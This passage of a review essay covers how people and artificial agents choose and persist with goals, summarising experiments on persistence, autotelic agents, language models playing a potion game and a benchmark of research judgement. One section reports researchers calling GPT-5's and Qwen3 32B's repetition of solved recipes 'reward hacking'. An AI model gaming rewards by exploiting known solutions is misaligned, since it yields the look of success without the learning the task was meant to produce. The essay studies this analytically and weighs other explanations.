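The same game gives some evidence that this persistence was a mistake. Of 23 patients with brain damage, five had damage in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind the forehead. These five persisted less and filled their nets faster than the other patients, and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random than other people's, so they were probably switching at better moments, though five patients is a very small sample.

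Outside such a simple game, people may need to ignore alternatives because pursuing even one goal takes nearly all their attention. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* (2020), Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues gave 111 people ten rounds to bring five measurements on an imaginary farm close to target values. The score combined the remaining distance from the targets with the resources used, so lower was better. The median score was 116 for people and 4.7 for an optimal planner. People typically adjusted two inputs at a time, while the planner adjusted four. Models with limited planning, limited attention or both described most participants better than the optimal planner.

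The farm experiment suggests that someone busy with a complicated goal has little planning capacity left for comparing it with others. It does not measure persistence, because the researchers set the goal and participants could not switch to another. The models are also incomplete, because they predicted that some starting situations would be easier for people, but those situations were not easier.

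### Keeping a goal before investing anything

Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tried to remove the usual reasons for persistence. They showed 56 adults four stories, each with two groups or characters in need of help, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens. Helping one took more work than helping the other, for example 20 mouse clicks instead of 5. Some people saw how much work each would take before choosing. The others chose first, then learned before starting work that their choice required the harder task and that they could switch. They could easily see the difference between the tasks.

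Other experiments tested children aged four to six, who copied simple or complicated drawings instead of clicking. In some trials, people also learned, after choosing, that the characters they wanted to help no longer needed it. The table shows the average number of stories in which people did the harder task:

| Participants | Saw the work first | Chose first | Chose first, then learned that help was no longer needed |
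|---|---|---|---|
| 56 adults | 1.14 of 4 | 2.89 of 4 | – |
| 41 adults | – | 1.41 of 2 | 0.85 of 2 |
| 42 children | 1.14 of 4 | 2.81 of 4 | – |
| 21 children | – | 1.5 of 2 | 1.0 of 2 |

Chu and Schulz suggest that people kept the harder task because a goal is rewarding as soon as someone adopts it, since it gives them something definite to think about and do. They describe this idea as speculative. Sunk costs can't explain the result because people had invested nothing, and habit can't because they had only just chosen the goal.

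Ordinary preference could explain much of the difference. Suppose someone cares enough about the lost kittens to click 15 extra times for them. If this person chose first, the researchers always attached the harder task to the kittens, and the person would do the extra clicks. If the person saw the work first, the kittens came with the harder task only half the time. The 1.14 harder tasks in the first column could therefore reflect strong preferences in as many as 2.28 of the four stories, and those preferences alone would produce 2.28 harder tasks among people who chose first. The adults did 2.89 and the children 2.81, so persistence might add only about half a harder task. The researchers chose pairs they expected to be equally popular, but two options can be equally popular overall even if each person strongly prefers one of them.

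The trials in which help was no longer needed show that people were not simply refusing to change their answer, but they don't show why people otherwise stayed with their choice. Once someone else has rescued the lost kittens, helping the hungry ones does more good, so anyone who cares about kittens has a reason to switch. A better test would measure how strongly each person prefers one group before asking them to commit to helping it. Chu and Schulz also note that people may have felt loyal to the animals they had chosen, which would matter less for a goal like making noodles.

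### Progress that nobody has to give up

In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) used a game that let players keep their progress when they changed goals, unlike the fishing game. Players collected cat, hat and car tokens, and seven of one kind made a suit worth 10 points. In each round they tried for one kind. One kind was easier to get than the other two, with a success rate of 80 per cent against 20 per cent in some blocks and a smaller difference in others. After every 30 rounds a different kind became the easy one, and players kept their unfinished suits.

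Suppose a player has five hats and one cat when cats become easy to get. The player needs either two more hats, with a 20 per cent chance of getting one each round, or six more cats, with an 80 per cent chance. The hats would take 10 rounds on average and the cats 7.5, so the player should collect cats now and return to hats when they are easy again. In the first two experiments, with 44 and 49 people, the suit with the most progress often differed from the one a forward-looking program would choose. In those rounds, players chose the suit with the most progress more often than the program's choice, and the further ahead that suit was, the stronger their preference for it.

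Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the choices with a quantity they call momentum:

momentum = share of the goal completed × current rate of progress.

The player above continues with the hats because their momentum is 5/7 × 0.2, or about 0.14, while the cats' momentum is 1/7 × 0.8, or about 0.11. In the full model, players must also learn the rate of progress from experience, so after a sudden change they still favor the old suit for a while.

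The momentum model fitted the choices better than several alternatives, including one in which players looked ahead but learned the odds imperfectly. A fourth experiment, with 39 people, used suits of four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but has completed 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the cars. The momentum model again fitted best, which suggests that players cared about the share they had completed as well as the number of tokens left.

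The effort of switching can't fully explain this, because players often left the suit with the most progress and then came back to it. The models also accounted separately for a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Sunk-cost reasoning is harder to rule out. Leaving a suit wasted nothing, but players might still have felt that it did. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal a widespread but previously unidentified psychological phenomenon* describes experiments in which people avoided retracing their steps even when doing so would have been quicker. One of the researchers attributes this to discomfort about wasting past effort. Progress may also make a goal more valuable in itself. This would resemble the value Chu and Schulz propose, except that it would build up gradually rather than appear all at once when the goal is chosen.

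### Switching rules and repeating choices

Changing goals often means changing which facts and rules to keep in mind. In *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* (Molinaro, Lidayan and Collins, 2025), 67 participants did a task in which goals came in pairs, and both goals in a pair required the same rule for choosing actions. The rewards encouraged participants to switch goals, but they still tended to persist too long, and when they switched, they preferred a goal with the same rule. Participants with a stronger preference for the same rule also slowed down more after switching to a goal with a different rule. An earlier abstract reported the same results from a pilot with 29 participants.

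When these people left a goal, they favored alternatives that used the same rule. The effort of switching rules therefore seems to affect which goal people choose next. It may have less effect on whether they leave, since they could have persisted for another reason. As a better test, the researchers planned to check whether people persist more when the alternatives require a different rule. Holton and colleagues doubt that the effort of switching fully explains persistence, because people readily change their plans for reaching a goal while keeping the goal.

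Similarity between goals can also cause problems when people switch. In three experiments in *Continuous goal representations*, people switched between goals defined by colour. Their previous goal still influenced their responses, more strongly when its colour was closer to the colours they were now seeing. A cook who switches from noodles to dumplings can keep the same dough in mind, but might absent-mindedly start stretching it into noodles.

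The evidence that repetition matters comes from simpler choices. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) reports nine experiments with 351 people and a re-analysis of data from 350 others. In one experiment, 49 people chose between abstract pictures shown in two pairs, and learned by trial and error how often each picture won 10 cents. In the first pair, A won 70 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. In the second, C won 70 per cent and D 40 per cent. People saw the first pair 50 times and the second 30 times, so they chose A more often than C. When they later had to choose between A and C, 71 per cent picked A, although the two were equally likely to win.

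In three similar experiments, 94 people saw both pairs equally often, but C's alternative was much worse than A's. People learned to choose C more consistently than A. When the two appeared together, 73 per cent preferred C. In both cases, most people favoured the picture they had chosen more often. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, found a similar bias for whole sequences of actions in 70 people.

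However, people who saw A more often also had more evidence that it was good. Wagner and colleagues found that people were more certain about the value of options they had chosen more often, so some may have preferred the safer choice. The task also didn't require people to plan how to reach a picture. Researchers could test whether repetition makes people keep goals by having them pursue one goal more often than another, giving them equally good information about both, and then offering a choice.

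Researchers could also test for habit by making the familiar goal worthless. *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit* (Holton, 2024) describes experiments in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then eats until it no longer wants any. An animal acting from habit keeps pressing, while one pursuing the food stops. Similarly, a cook who makes noodles out of habit might start the dough even after hearing that the guests have cancelled.

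### When staying is worth it

Holton and colleagues propose three benefits of stable goals. The first is that they save thought, as Bratman argued. The second is that they protect against temptation. People often discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the value of a meal is its rating divided by 1 plus the delay in hours. A takeaway at six o'clock is rated 4, and a home-made dinner at seven is rated 6. At one o'clock, the takeaway is worth 4/6, or 0.67, and the dinner 6/7, or 0.86. At six, when the cook walks past the takeaway, it is worth 4 and the dinner only 6/2, or 3, so the cook has to keep to the earlier decision to get the higher-rated meal.

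The third benefit is motivation. People often choose a goal for reasons that are too general to guide each action. In an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, someone joins a game for exercise or company, but once it begins they want to win. The player can decide what to do next by trying to win, but not just by wanting to be healthy. But they may keep trying to win after the game has stopped being healthy or enjoyable.

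Other people may also rely on a goal. If a friend has crossed town to buy flour for the noodles, the cook who switches to crab wastes the friend's trip and may find it harder to get help next time.

These benefits help to separate sensible persistence from mistakes. The cook learns nothing new from the smell of a takeaway, so giving in to it would only replace a careful judgement with a hasty one. The neighbour's crab, however, is new information. If the cook would have chosen crab at breakfast had it been available, and changing plans is still easy, the cook gains nothing by sticking with noodles.

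Persistence is also more reasonable when circumstances change gradually. In Aenugu and O'Doherty's simulations of their game, an agent guided by momentum did almost as well as one that planned ahead when the odds changed slowly, but fell behind when they changed abruptly. Momentum requires less computation than planning, so it could be a good rule for someone whose prospects rarely change suddenly.

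But the actual players knew that the odds changed every 30 rounds. They did about as well as the planning program when the three kinds of token were almost equally easy to get, so persistence hurt them little in that case. They did much worse than the program when one kind was far easier. Players switched more readily as the difference grew, but not enough. In a third experiment, 67 people learned before each block how large the difference would be, though not which kind was easiest. They persisted less and scored better, but still scored well below the program.

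Players could have avoided most of this shortfall without the effort of planning ahead, by following a simple rule of finding the easiest kind of token in each block and collecting it until the block ended. In simulations, this rule did about as well as planning ahead. In the third experiment, it described 42 per cent of players better than momentum did, and those players completed more suits than the others.

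## How artificial agents choose their own goals

Researchers can count every attempt an artificial agent makes and every hour of computing it uses, whereas nobody can directly count the mental effort a person puts into choosing a goal. Researchers can also change how the agent picks its goals while leaving everything else the same.

### A loop of choosing and practising

An autotelic agent sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Most such agents repeat four steps:

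1. Propose some possible goals, or take them from a list.
2. Estimate how promising each goal is and pick one.
3. Practise it.
4. Use the result to improve both the skill and the estimates.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) ran this loop in Little-Zoo, a text-based game. Each goal combines an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a set of objects. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, give the grown plant to a baby cow and give the grown cow to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. If the objects don't include water, the goal is impossible. The researchers gave the agent, a small language model, a list of 25,000 goals, so it didn't have to invent its own. Eighty per cent of the goals were impossible, and only 25 involved growing a carnivore.

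Practice uses most of the computation. A training run of 500,000 attempts took 80 hours on a powerful graphics processor. An agent that chose goals at random would spend four-fifths of that time on impossible goals and try to grow a carnivore only once in every 1,000 attempts. Better estimates in the second step can therefore save a lot of practice, as long as they don't take too much computation.

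### Measuring progress or predicting it

Many agents favour the goals on which they are making the most learning progress, which may also guide people's choices. The most accurate way to measure this progress is to pause practice and test every goal. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once after every 1,000 practice attempts would mean 25 tests per attempt. The agent could instead use its practice results, which requires no extra tests. But 500,000 attempts spread evenly over the goals give only 20 per goal, too few to measure progress well. This method also misses progress that carries over from one goal to another. If growing carrots makes the agent better at growing cucumbers, its record for cucumbers stays the same.

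Earlier systems dealt with these problems by pooling results from similar goals. According to Gaven and colleagues, some divided a small range of goals into regions and tracked progress in each, while others relied on experts to group the goals. These methods let physical robots learn to use tools in a few dozen hours. They work less well for goals described in ordinary language, because it is hard to say in advance which of those goals belong together.

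MAGELLAN uses a language model to work out which goals are similar. It trains a second version of the agent's language model to predict, from a goal's description, how likely the agent is to succeed:

1. After each attempt, the agent records the goal and whether it succeeded.
2. At intervals, it trains the predictor on its 5,000 most recent results, and keeps copies of earlier versions of the predictor.
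3. It estimates its progress on any goal g by comparing the current version with an earlier one:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

where C(g) is the predicted probability of success.

4. It then chooses a goal with a probability proportional to this progress. Some of its choices are completely random, starting at 100 per cent and falling to 20 per cent.

For example, if the predicted chance of growing a lion has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance of growing a wolf from 0.2 to 0.3, the agent is three times as likely to practise growing the lion as the wolf. It will rarely choose a goal that it always or never reaches, because its predictions for such goals do not change. Each result also changes the predictions for similar goals, including some that the agent has never tried.

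Gaven and colleagues trained eight agents with each method. Of the methods that did not use experts' groupings of goals (choosing at random, relying on the agent's own results, and MAGELLAN), only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of 90 per cent on all four types of possible goal. On goals that the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were wrong by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that relied on results, which could only predict that the agent would always fail. Using the experts' groups gave an error of 0.09 and faster learning, because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could easily avoid.

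The predictor needs no additional test attempts, but training and running it takes computation. It also helps only with goals that resemble ones the agent is already learning. When the researchers replaced the whole list of goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN identified the new carnivore goals as promising, and the agent continued with them. When they replaced the list while the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN gave no advantage, and the agent had to find a promising goal by chance.

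### Goals that make other goals easier

Practising one goal can make another easier, which Weitzman's search rule doesn't account for. For example, a cook who learns to make noodle dough has also learned part of how to make dumplings.

Learning progress doesn't capture this benefit. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives the example of an agent in Craftax, a survival game, whose only important goal is to have 64 pieces of wood. The agent makes no measurable progress on this goal until it first succeeds, and its progress towards 32 pieces seems worthless because that goal has no importance of its own.

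Their solution is to ask a language model two questions about the goals before training begins. The first is which goals would become easier after learning each one. The agent then scores a goal by

score = progress × (importance + αD),

where D measures how much the goal would help with others and α sets how much this counts. Suppose the language model rates the help that 16 pieces of wood give towards 32 at 0.8, and the help that 32 give towards 64 at 0.9. The indirect help from 16 towards 64 is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or a little less if the agent discounts longer chains.

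The second question is which skills would show that the agent is ready for a goal it has never reached. If the goal is 64 pieces of wood, the language model might give 32 pieces a weight of 0.8 and a wooden pickaxe a weight of 0.2. If the agent succeeds at these 90 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively, its readiness for the goal is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The agent devotes some of its practice to goals it seems ready for.

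Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on a list of 256 goals, with one goal at a time as the target. After about 1.5 billion steps, these were the average success rates:

| Target | Practised only the target | Used learning progress | Also used the language model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

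Results varied widely among the five runs for each target. Most of the improvement came from the first question. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the language model's answers made little difference to an ordinary agent's final results. They helped more when the agent could reuse whole skills it had already learned, raising its average success rate from 25.5 to 31.3 per cent.

The agent in *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also reuses skills. A language model divides a goal into subgoals that the agent can already reach, and a smaller network carries them out. When the agent reaches the goal, the smaller network learns the whole sequence as a single skill, which the language model can use in later plans. Each additional decision by the language model also reduces the value of later success. If a discount factor of 0.99 is applied 10 times per decision, the reduction is about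 10 per cent (0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90). This favours turning familiar plans into skills that need few further decisions. The mechanism affects how the agent pursues a goal but doesn't determine which goal it picks.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

An agent that chooses goals only by how much progress it makes on them could keep choosing trivial ones. A cook, for example, could learn to make risotto with 301 grains of rice, then with 302, and make progress each time. A system called OMNI was designed to avoid this by combining learning progress with a language model's judgements about which tasks are interesting. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), also uses language models to write new tasks as computer code, so the agent isn't limited to a fixed list.

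Molinaro and colleagues explain that these systems rely on the assumption that language models have learned people's sense of what is interesting from human writing. This is plausible because people write a great deal about what they find worth doing. But people also write about many things because those things are common or easy to explain, so a model might learn to propose typical goals instead of interesting ones.

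In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks. It could read and write files, run code and keep notes between sessions. The programs it chose to write were all common programming exercises: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that check for square numbers.

It also repeated tasks, often because it hadn't recorded that it had already done them. Someone watching could mistake this repetition for a preference or an attempt to save effort. The agent chose more varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to write down each task, what it did and the result. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. This was an informal study of one small model, so it doesn't show how often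 larger ones would do the same.

### Language models in the potion game

Molinaro and colleagues compared language models with people more directly by giving five models the students' potion game. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Each played a text version of the game 50 times. After two assigned attempts at each potion, the models had the same 144 free choices and surprise test as the students. On each turn, the model received a record of everything it had done so far.

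| Player | Success in the game | Success in the test | Chose the same potion twice in a row | Effective number of potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

The last column shows how varied the choices were. A player who chose all six potions equally often scores 6, and one who chose the same potion every time scores 1.

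GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B usually found one recipe and kept using it, so they did better than the students during the game and much worse in the test. A player who knew only one of the six recipes would score 17 per cent in the test. Eight students had also kept to a few potions, but they still scored 46 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in all 50 games and usually kept choosing it without finding the recipe.

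Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the students. It repeated potions about as often as they did, and chose two-ingredient potions on 62 per cent of turns, compared with their 61 per cent. But it nearly always learned every recipe, whereas some students learned almost all of them and others hardly any. It also tried ingredients in the order they appeared much less often than the students did. On a combined measure of all these habits, every model differed more from its most similar student than the students typically differed from one another.

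Molinaro and colleagues then asked three of the models to reason step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. GPT-5's success rate rose to 99 per cent in the game and 32 per cent in the test, but it repeated potions even more often, on 98 per cent of turns. Qwen3 32B repeated them less often, on 69 per cent of turns, and its test score doubled to 38 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the recipes sooner and spent more of the game going through them in turn.

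Telling the models to act like students taking part for course credit had little effect on GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro less like the students: the model went through the full set of potions about ten times per game, while the students did so twice. The researchers also replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and then with made-up words. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate in the game rose to 45 per cent with the moves and 17 per cent with the made-up words, but it still repeated almost every choice.

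The students had played on a screen, so the researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the original game through a web browser. It repeated potions on 84 per cent of turns, and often repeated the same ingredients even after they had failed. It succeeded on 27 per cent of turns and scored 18 per cent in the test. The difference between text and pictures therefore doesn't explain why the models and students behaved differently.

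The models also played the fishing game, in which people tend to keep filling a net for too long. GPT-5 persisted longer than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as long. Centaur switched too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its catch in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. The human data were public, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have resembled people partly because it was trained on those data.

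Newer models have since replaced all of these, including GPT-5.4, and may choose differently. The results are also only indirect evidence about OMNI-EPIC. A model that plays the same potion 144 times might still judge correctly which of two new tasks a person would find more interesting. And a system for training agents needs goals that are useful to learn from, whether or not students would choose them.

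### Why repeat a solved potion?

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 saved almost no computation by repeating a solved potion, even though its choices look like those of someone avoiding the effort of finding a new recipe. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word it writes, whether the word names an old potion or a new one. The models wrote only a potion's number and the names of its ingredients, and they had to play all 144 turns whatever they chose. When GPT-5 reasoned before each choice, it had more computation to use in looking for alternatives, yet it repeated potions more often.

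Another possibility is that training taught the models to seek success. Developers often train language models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent that has found a reliable way to succeed gets no extra reward for trying something else. Molinaro and colleagues describe what GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did as "reward hacking", meaning that they used known solutions to get positive feedback, even though nobody had offered them a reward.

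Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, provide evidence that training agents on tasks can make them discover less when they explore. They told agents to explore text-based games for up to 100 steps, without giving them a task, and measured how much of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions the agents found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent of the items before training and 18.8 per cent afterwards. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent.

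The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with one round of exploration for every five rounds on tasks, rewarding it for each item it discovered. This raised its average success on tasks from 68.4 to 70.9 per cent, and to 73.1 per cent if it could explore before receiving the task. The version trained only on tasks did slightly worse if it explored first, at 67.4 per cent, probably because it collected little useful information. It also tended to get stuck, repeating earlier actions 63 per cent of the time in the tasks it failed, compared with 25 per cent after the mixed training.

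Ye and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, so their results are good evidence that rewarding only success can narrow exploration. However, they studied how agents explore a place, not how agents choose goals. Training for success also can't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 kept choosing potions they had failed to make.

The prompt may explain more of this. It described how to fill a flask but gave the player no goal, so a model could reasonably conclude that the aim was to fill as many flasks as possible. By that standard, GPT-5 played well. The record of earlier turns may also encourage repetition, because language models learn to continue patterns in text, such as a long list of identical choices. Molinaro and colleagues found that shortening the record to as few as 12 turns hardly changed the models' choices of potion, but 12 identical choices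 are still a pattern that a model could continue.

Instructions can affect how much an agent explores. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent of the items on the checklist when Ye and colleagues told it to explore, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely explored the potions when it wasn't told to. The models and games were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To separate the explanations, researchers could change one thing at a time:

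- **The aim:** They could tell the model that a test of all six recipes will follow. If it then learned them all, it was able to search before but had no reason to.
- **The record:** They could replace the list of turns with a table of the recipes already tried for each potion. If repetition fell, the pattern in the list was partly responsible.
- **The training:** They could give the same prompt to one model before and after training on tasks. If it repeated solved potions only afterwards, training was the cause.
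- **The computation:** They could let the model reason freely but deduct points for each word. If it repeated potions more as the deduction grew, it was weighing the cost of thinking.

### Choosing research projects

In the potion game, a model can find out whether a recipe works by trying it. But a research project may take months to show whether it was a good idea, so a researcher has to judge much of its promise beforehand. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this judgement a bottleneck for AI systems that carry out their own research, and they build a test from 1,099 machine-learning proposals.

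In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models agree with experienced researchers about which AI safety projects are better. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in response to research questions. Researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers felt strongly confident.

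Even on these relatively clear cases, other researchers would have agreed with the preferred choice only about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best at other kinds of task. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could match researchers.

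Part of the difficulty may be that models confuse how well a proposal answers its question with whether it is worth carrying out. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, there was some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the commenter's estimate, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More thought might well improve both sets of judgements. But people choosing among many projects can't investigate each one at length, so how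 well they judge in ten minutes matters too.

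## Whether limits can explain goal choice without a reward function

The formulas that artificial agents used to choose goals all needed a term that counted in a goal's favour. For MAGELLAN this was learning progress, and for the Craftax agent it was progress multiplied by importance. Limits on time and computation only give reasons against choosing a goal. An account based on limits therefore has to add a reason to choose a goal, or show that none is needed.

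The claim that limits can explain goal choice without reward can be read in two ways. The weaker claim is that people need no special internal reward for novelty or progress, because a better dinner is reason enough to look for a new dish. A stronger claim is that saving effort is the only source of value people need. The preprint that offers an account "without appealing to intrinsic rewards" depends only on the weaker claim.

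### An agent that only saves effort

A short argument counts against the bold version:

1. A goal that an agent has not yet reached takes some effort to reach.
2. A goal that it has already reached takes none.
3. An agent that only minimises effort chooses whichever goal takes the least.
4. Therefore it chooses a goal it has already reached, and does nothing.

A cook of this kind who is sitting on the sofa would adopt the goal of sitting on the sofa. If the goal had to be something not yet achieved, the cook would choose one that takes almost no effort, such as moving to the other end of the sofa. A rule that goals must be new, or some distance away, would get the cook into the kitchen. But such a rule treats new or distant goals as worth having, so it still relies on a judgment of worth.

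In ShapeWorld, Byers and colleagues gave every goal the same reward of 1, so the agent's choices seem to depend only on differences in effort. But the rules also required the agent to choose a goal, different from its earlier ones, before it knew where it would start. In the simplified calculation given earlier, three circles had an average value of about −3.7, so an agent that could choose no goal, for a value of 0, would have done so. The reward would have to be about 7.5 to make the circles worth pursuing.

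Paying an agent for every goal it reaches is not enough either. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that an agent maximising this kind of reward would keep choosing the nearest goal it could achieve. Gershman proposes that agents also favour goals that will turn out better than they currently estimate:

score = αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂).

V is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, V̂ is its current estimate of that value, and α sets how much ordinary value counts. Gershman gives each goal a reward of 1, but the formula also works with the cook's ratings. Suppose the cook correctly rates risotto at 10 but rates noodles at 6 when they would average 9. With α at 0.5, risotto scores 5. Noodles score 6, with 4.5 from their value and 1.5 from the cook's underestimate, so the cook tries the noodles. Once the estimate rises to 9, noodles score only 4.5, and the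 cook goes back to risotto.

This could explain why students left potions they had mastered. But an agent can't calculate V − V̂ for itself, because if it knew V it would correct its estimate. It would instead have to learn which kinds of goals tend to exceed its expectations.

Gershman's formula derives a goal's worth from a higher-level reward, not from limits. Gershman also notes that we can always rewrite choosing a goal and then choosing actions as one larger reward problem, if we count the agent's own condition as part of the state. Keeping the two choices separate helps because an agent with a fixed goal has far fewer states to consider. Limits can therefore explain why an agent adopts goals instead of weighing every outcome at every step, but they don't explain what makes any goal worth reaching.

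### Why value seems unable to choose a goal

The natural way to supply worth is to ask how valuable each goal would be. Amir and colleagues object that this is viciously circular:

1. An agent's goal determines what is valuable to it.
2. To choose a goal by its value, the agent must know what is valuable before it has the goal.
3. By the first premise, nothing is valuable to it before then.
4. Therefore an agent cannot use value to choose its goals.

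The first premise is true of only some values. Springy dough matters to the cook only once noodles are the goal, but the cook cares about eating well and pleasing the guests whatever the dish, and can compare dishes by these more general values. Resource-rational accounts work this way. Lieder and Griffiths start with a utility function and then add limits on how well a mind can pursue it.

Amir and colleagues also object that accounts of this kind do not explain why an agent has one utility function and not another, or why it weighs utility only against computation when energy, emotional strain and relations with other people are limited too. If we answer by giving the agent preferences about its preferences, we need to explain those as well, and so on without end.

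The objection about resources is easier to answer. A cook can count tiredness or a friend's disappointment as well as thinking time, and a researcher can include them too if each can be measured. The objection about utility is correct, but it applies equally to theories of reward, which also begin with a function that needs explaining. Evolution may explain part of that function.

### Choosing goals by how far behaviour must change

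Amir and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by judging goals by the distinctions they create. Someone who wants to walk to the park can treat six routes as equivalent. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass the café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call each group a "telic state", from the Greek for an end or purpose. In the full theory, a telic state is a set of probability distributions over experiences, and the agent finds all the distributions in the set equally good.

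They then consider how much an agent would have to change its behaviour to move between these states. They measure a change with a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ new(x) log₂[new(x) / old(x)],

where old(x) and new(x) are the probabilities of an experience x before and after the change. If the cook makes risotto on 90 per cent of evenings and noodles on 10 per cent, changing to an even split is a change of 0.74 bits. Changing to noodles every time is a change of 3.32 bits. A cook who can manage only 1 bit at a time can't do this at once, but can move to an even split first and then to noodles every time, since the second change is exactly 1 bit.

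A goal is "telic-controllable" if the agent can reach every telic state through a finite number of such limited changes. Amir and colleagues propose telic-controllability as a test for choosing goals. In a chess opening, for example, checkmate is a poor goal for a player who can see only a few moves ahead, while developing the pieces and controlling the centre are goals the player can act on. In a simulation, their agent moved at random along a line and preferred to end in one region rather than another. The preferred region might contain food, and the other an unpleasant puff of air. When they moved the preferred region out of the agent's reach, their algorithm added an intermediate goal that brought it back within reach.

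This is a sensible way to adjust a goal to an agent's abilities, but it doesn't explain what makes a goal worth pursuing. The algorithm needs the agent's current goal as an input, so the agent already prefers the food. An agent that preferred the puff of air would draw the same distinctions between outcomes, and its goal would be equally controllable. An agent that cared about nothing would have only one telic state and would already be in it, so it would pass the test without changing.

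Amir and colleagues weigh the effort of changing behaviour against the fineness of an agent's distinctions. This could rule out an agent that cares about nothing, but only if fine distinctions are worth having. They accept that their proposal still needs a standard for what makes a set of distinctions desirable, and suggest that some properties are desirable whatever the goal. Being able to get what one wants is plausibly such a property, but because it is desirable whatever the goal, it can't determine what to want. They accurately describe their theory as a complement to reward-based theories.

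### Choosing a final end for a reason

Philosophers have long faced a similar problem about reasons. Someone may run to get fit and get fit to stay healthy, but eventually they reach something they want for its own sake, a final end. On a common view, people can reason about how to achieve their final ends but not about which ones to have. The philosopher Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, an essay that first appeared in 1994, argues that people can choose final ends rationally too:

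1. Some of a person's ends are ends of acquiring ends, such as settling on a career.
2. Adopting a final end can achieve one of these.
3. A choice is rational if it serves an end that the person has.
4. Therefore a person can rationally choose a final end.

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one. She decides to become a surgeon. That decision achieves her earlier end, which Schmidtz calls "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because it gives birth to other ends. Similarly, a cook with a free evening may want a project before wanting to make any particular dish.

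Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate need not pursue surgery only as a means of having a career. A person might develop a love of writing because it helps them get a university job, then keep writing after they retire. Kate has already settled on a career, so that end no longer guides what she does, and she can come to value surgery for its own sake.

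Kate's wish for a career still needs a reason. Schmidtz suggests that it belongs to a broader end of finding something to live for, and offers three options from there. We can take the broader end as given. We can justify it by survival, since people with something to live for are more determined to survive, and take survival as given. Or we can add that survival becomes a means to the ends people acquire along the way, so that every end eventually has a justification.

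The third version forms a circle, but Schmidtz says that the process has to start from some desire that the person simply has, for survival, happiness or relief from boredom. Schmidtz compares this starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket needs but leaves behind. This confirms that limits can't explain goal choice without some source of worth, though very little may be enough. Kate doesn't need an inherited value for every career, only a wish for something to do with her life and some way of judging how well each career would meet it.

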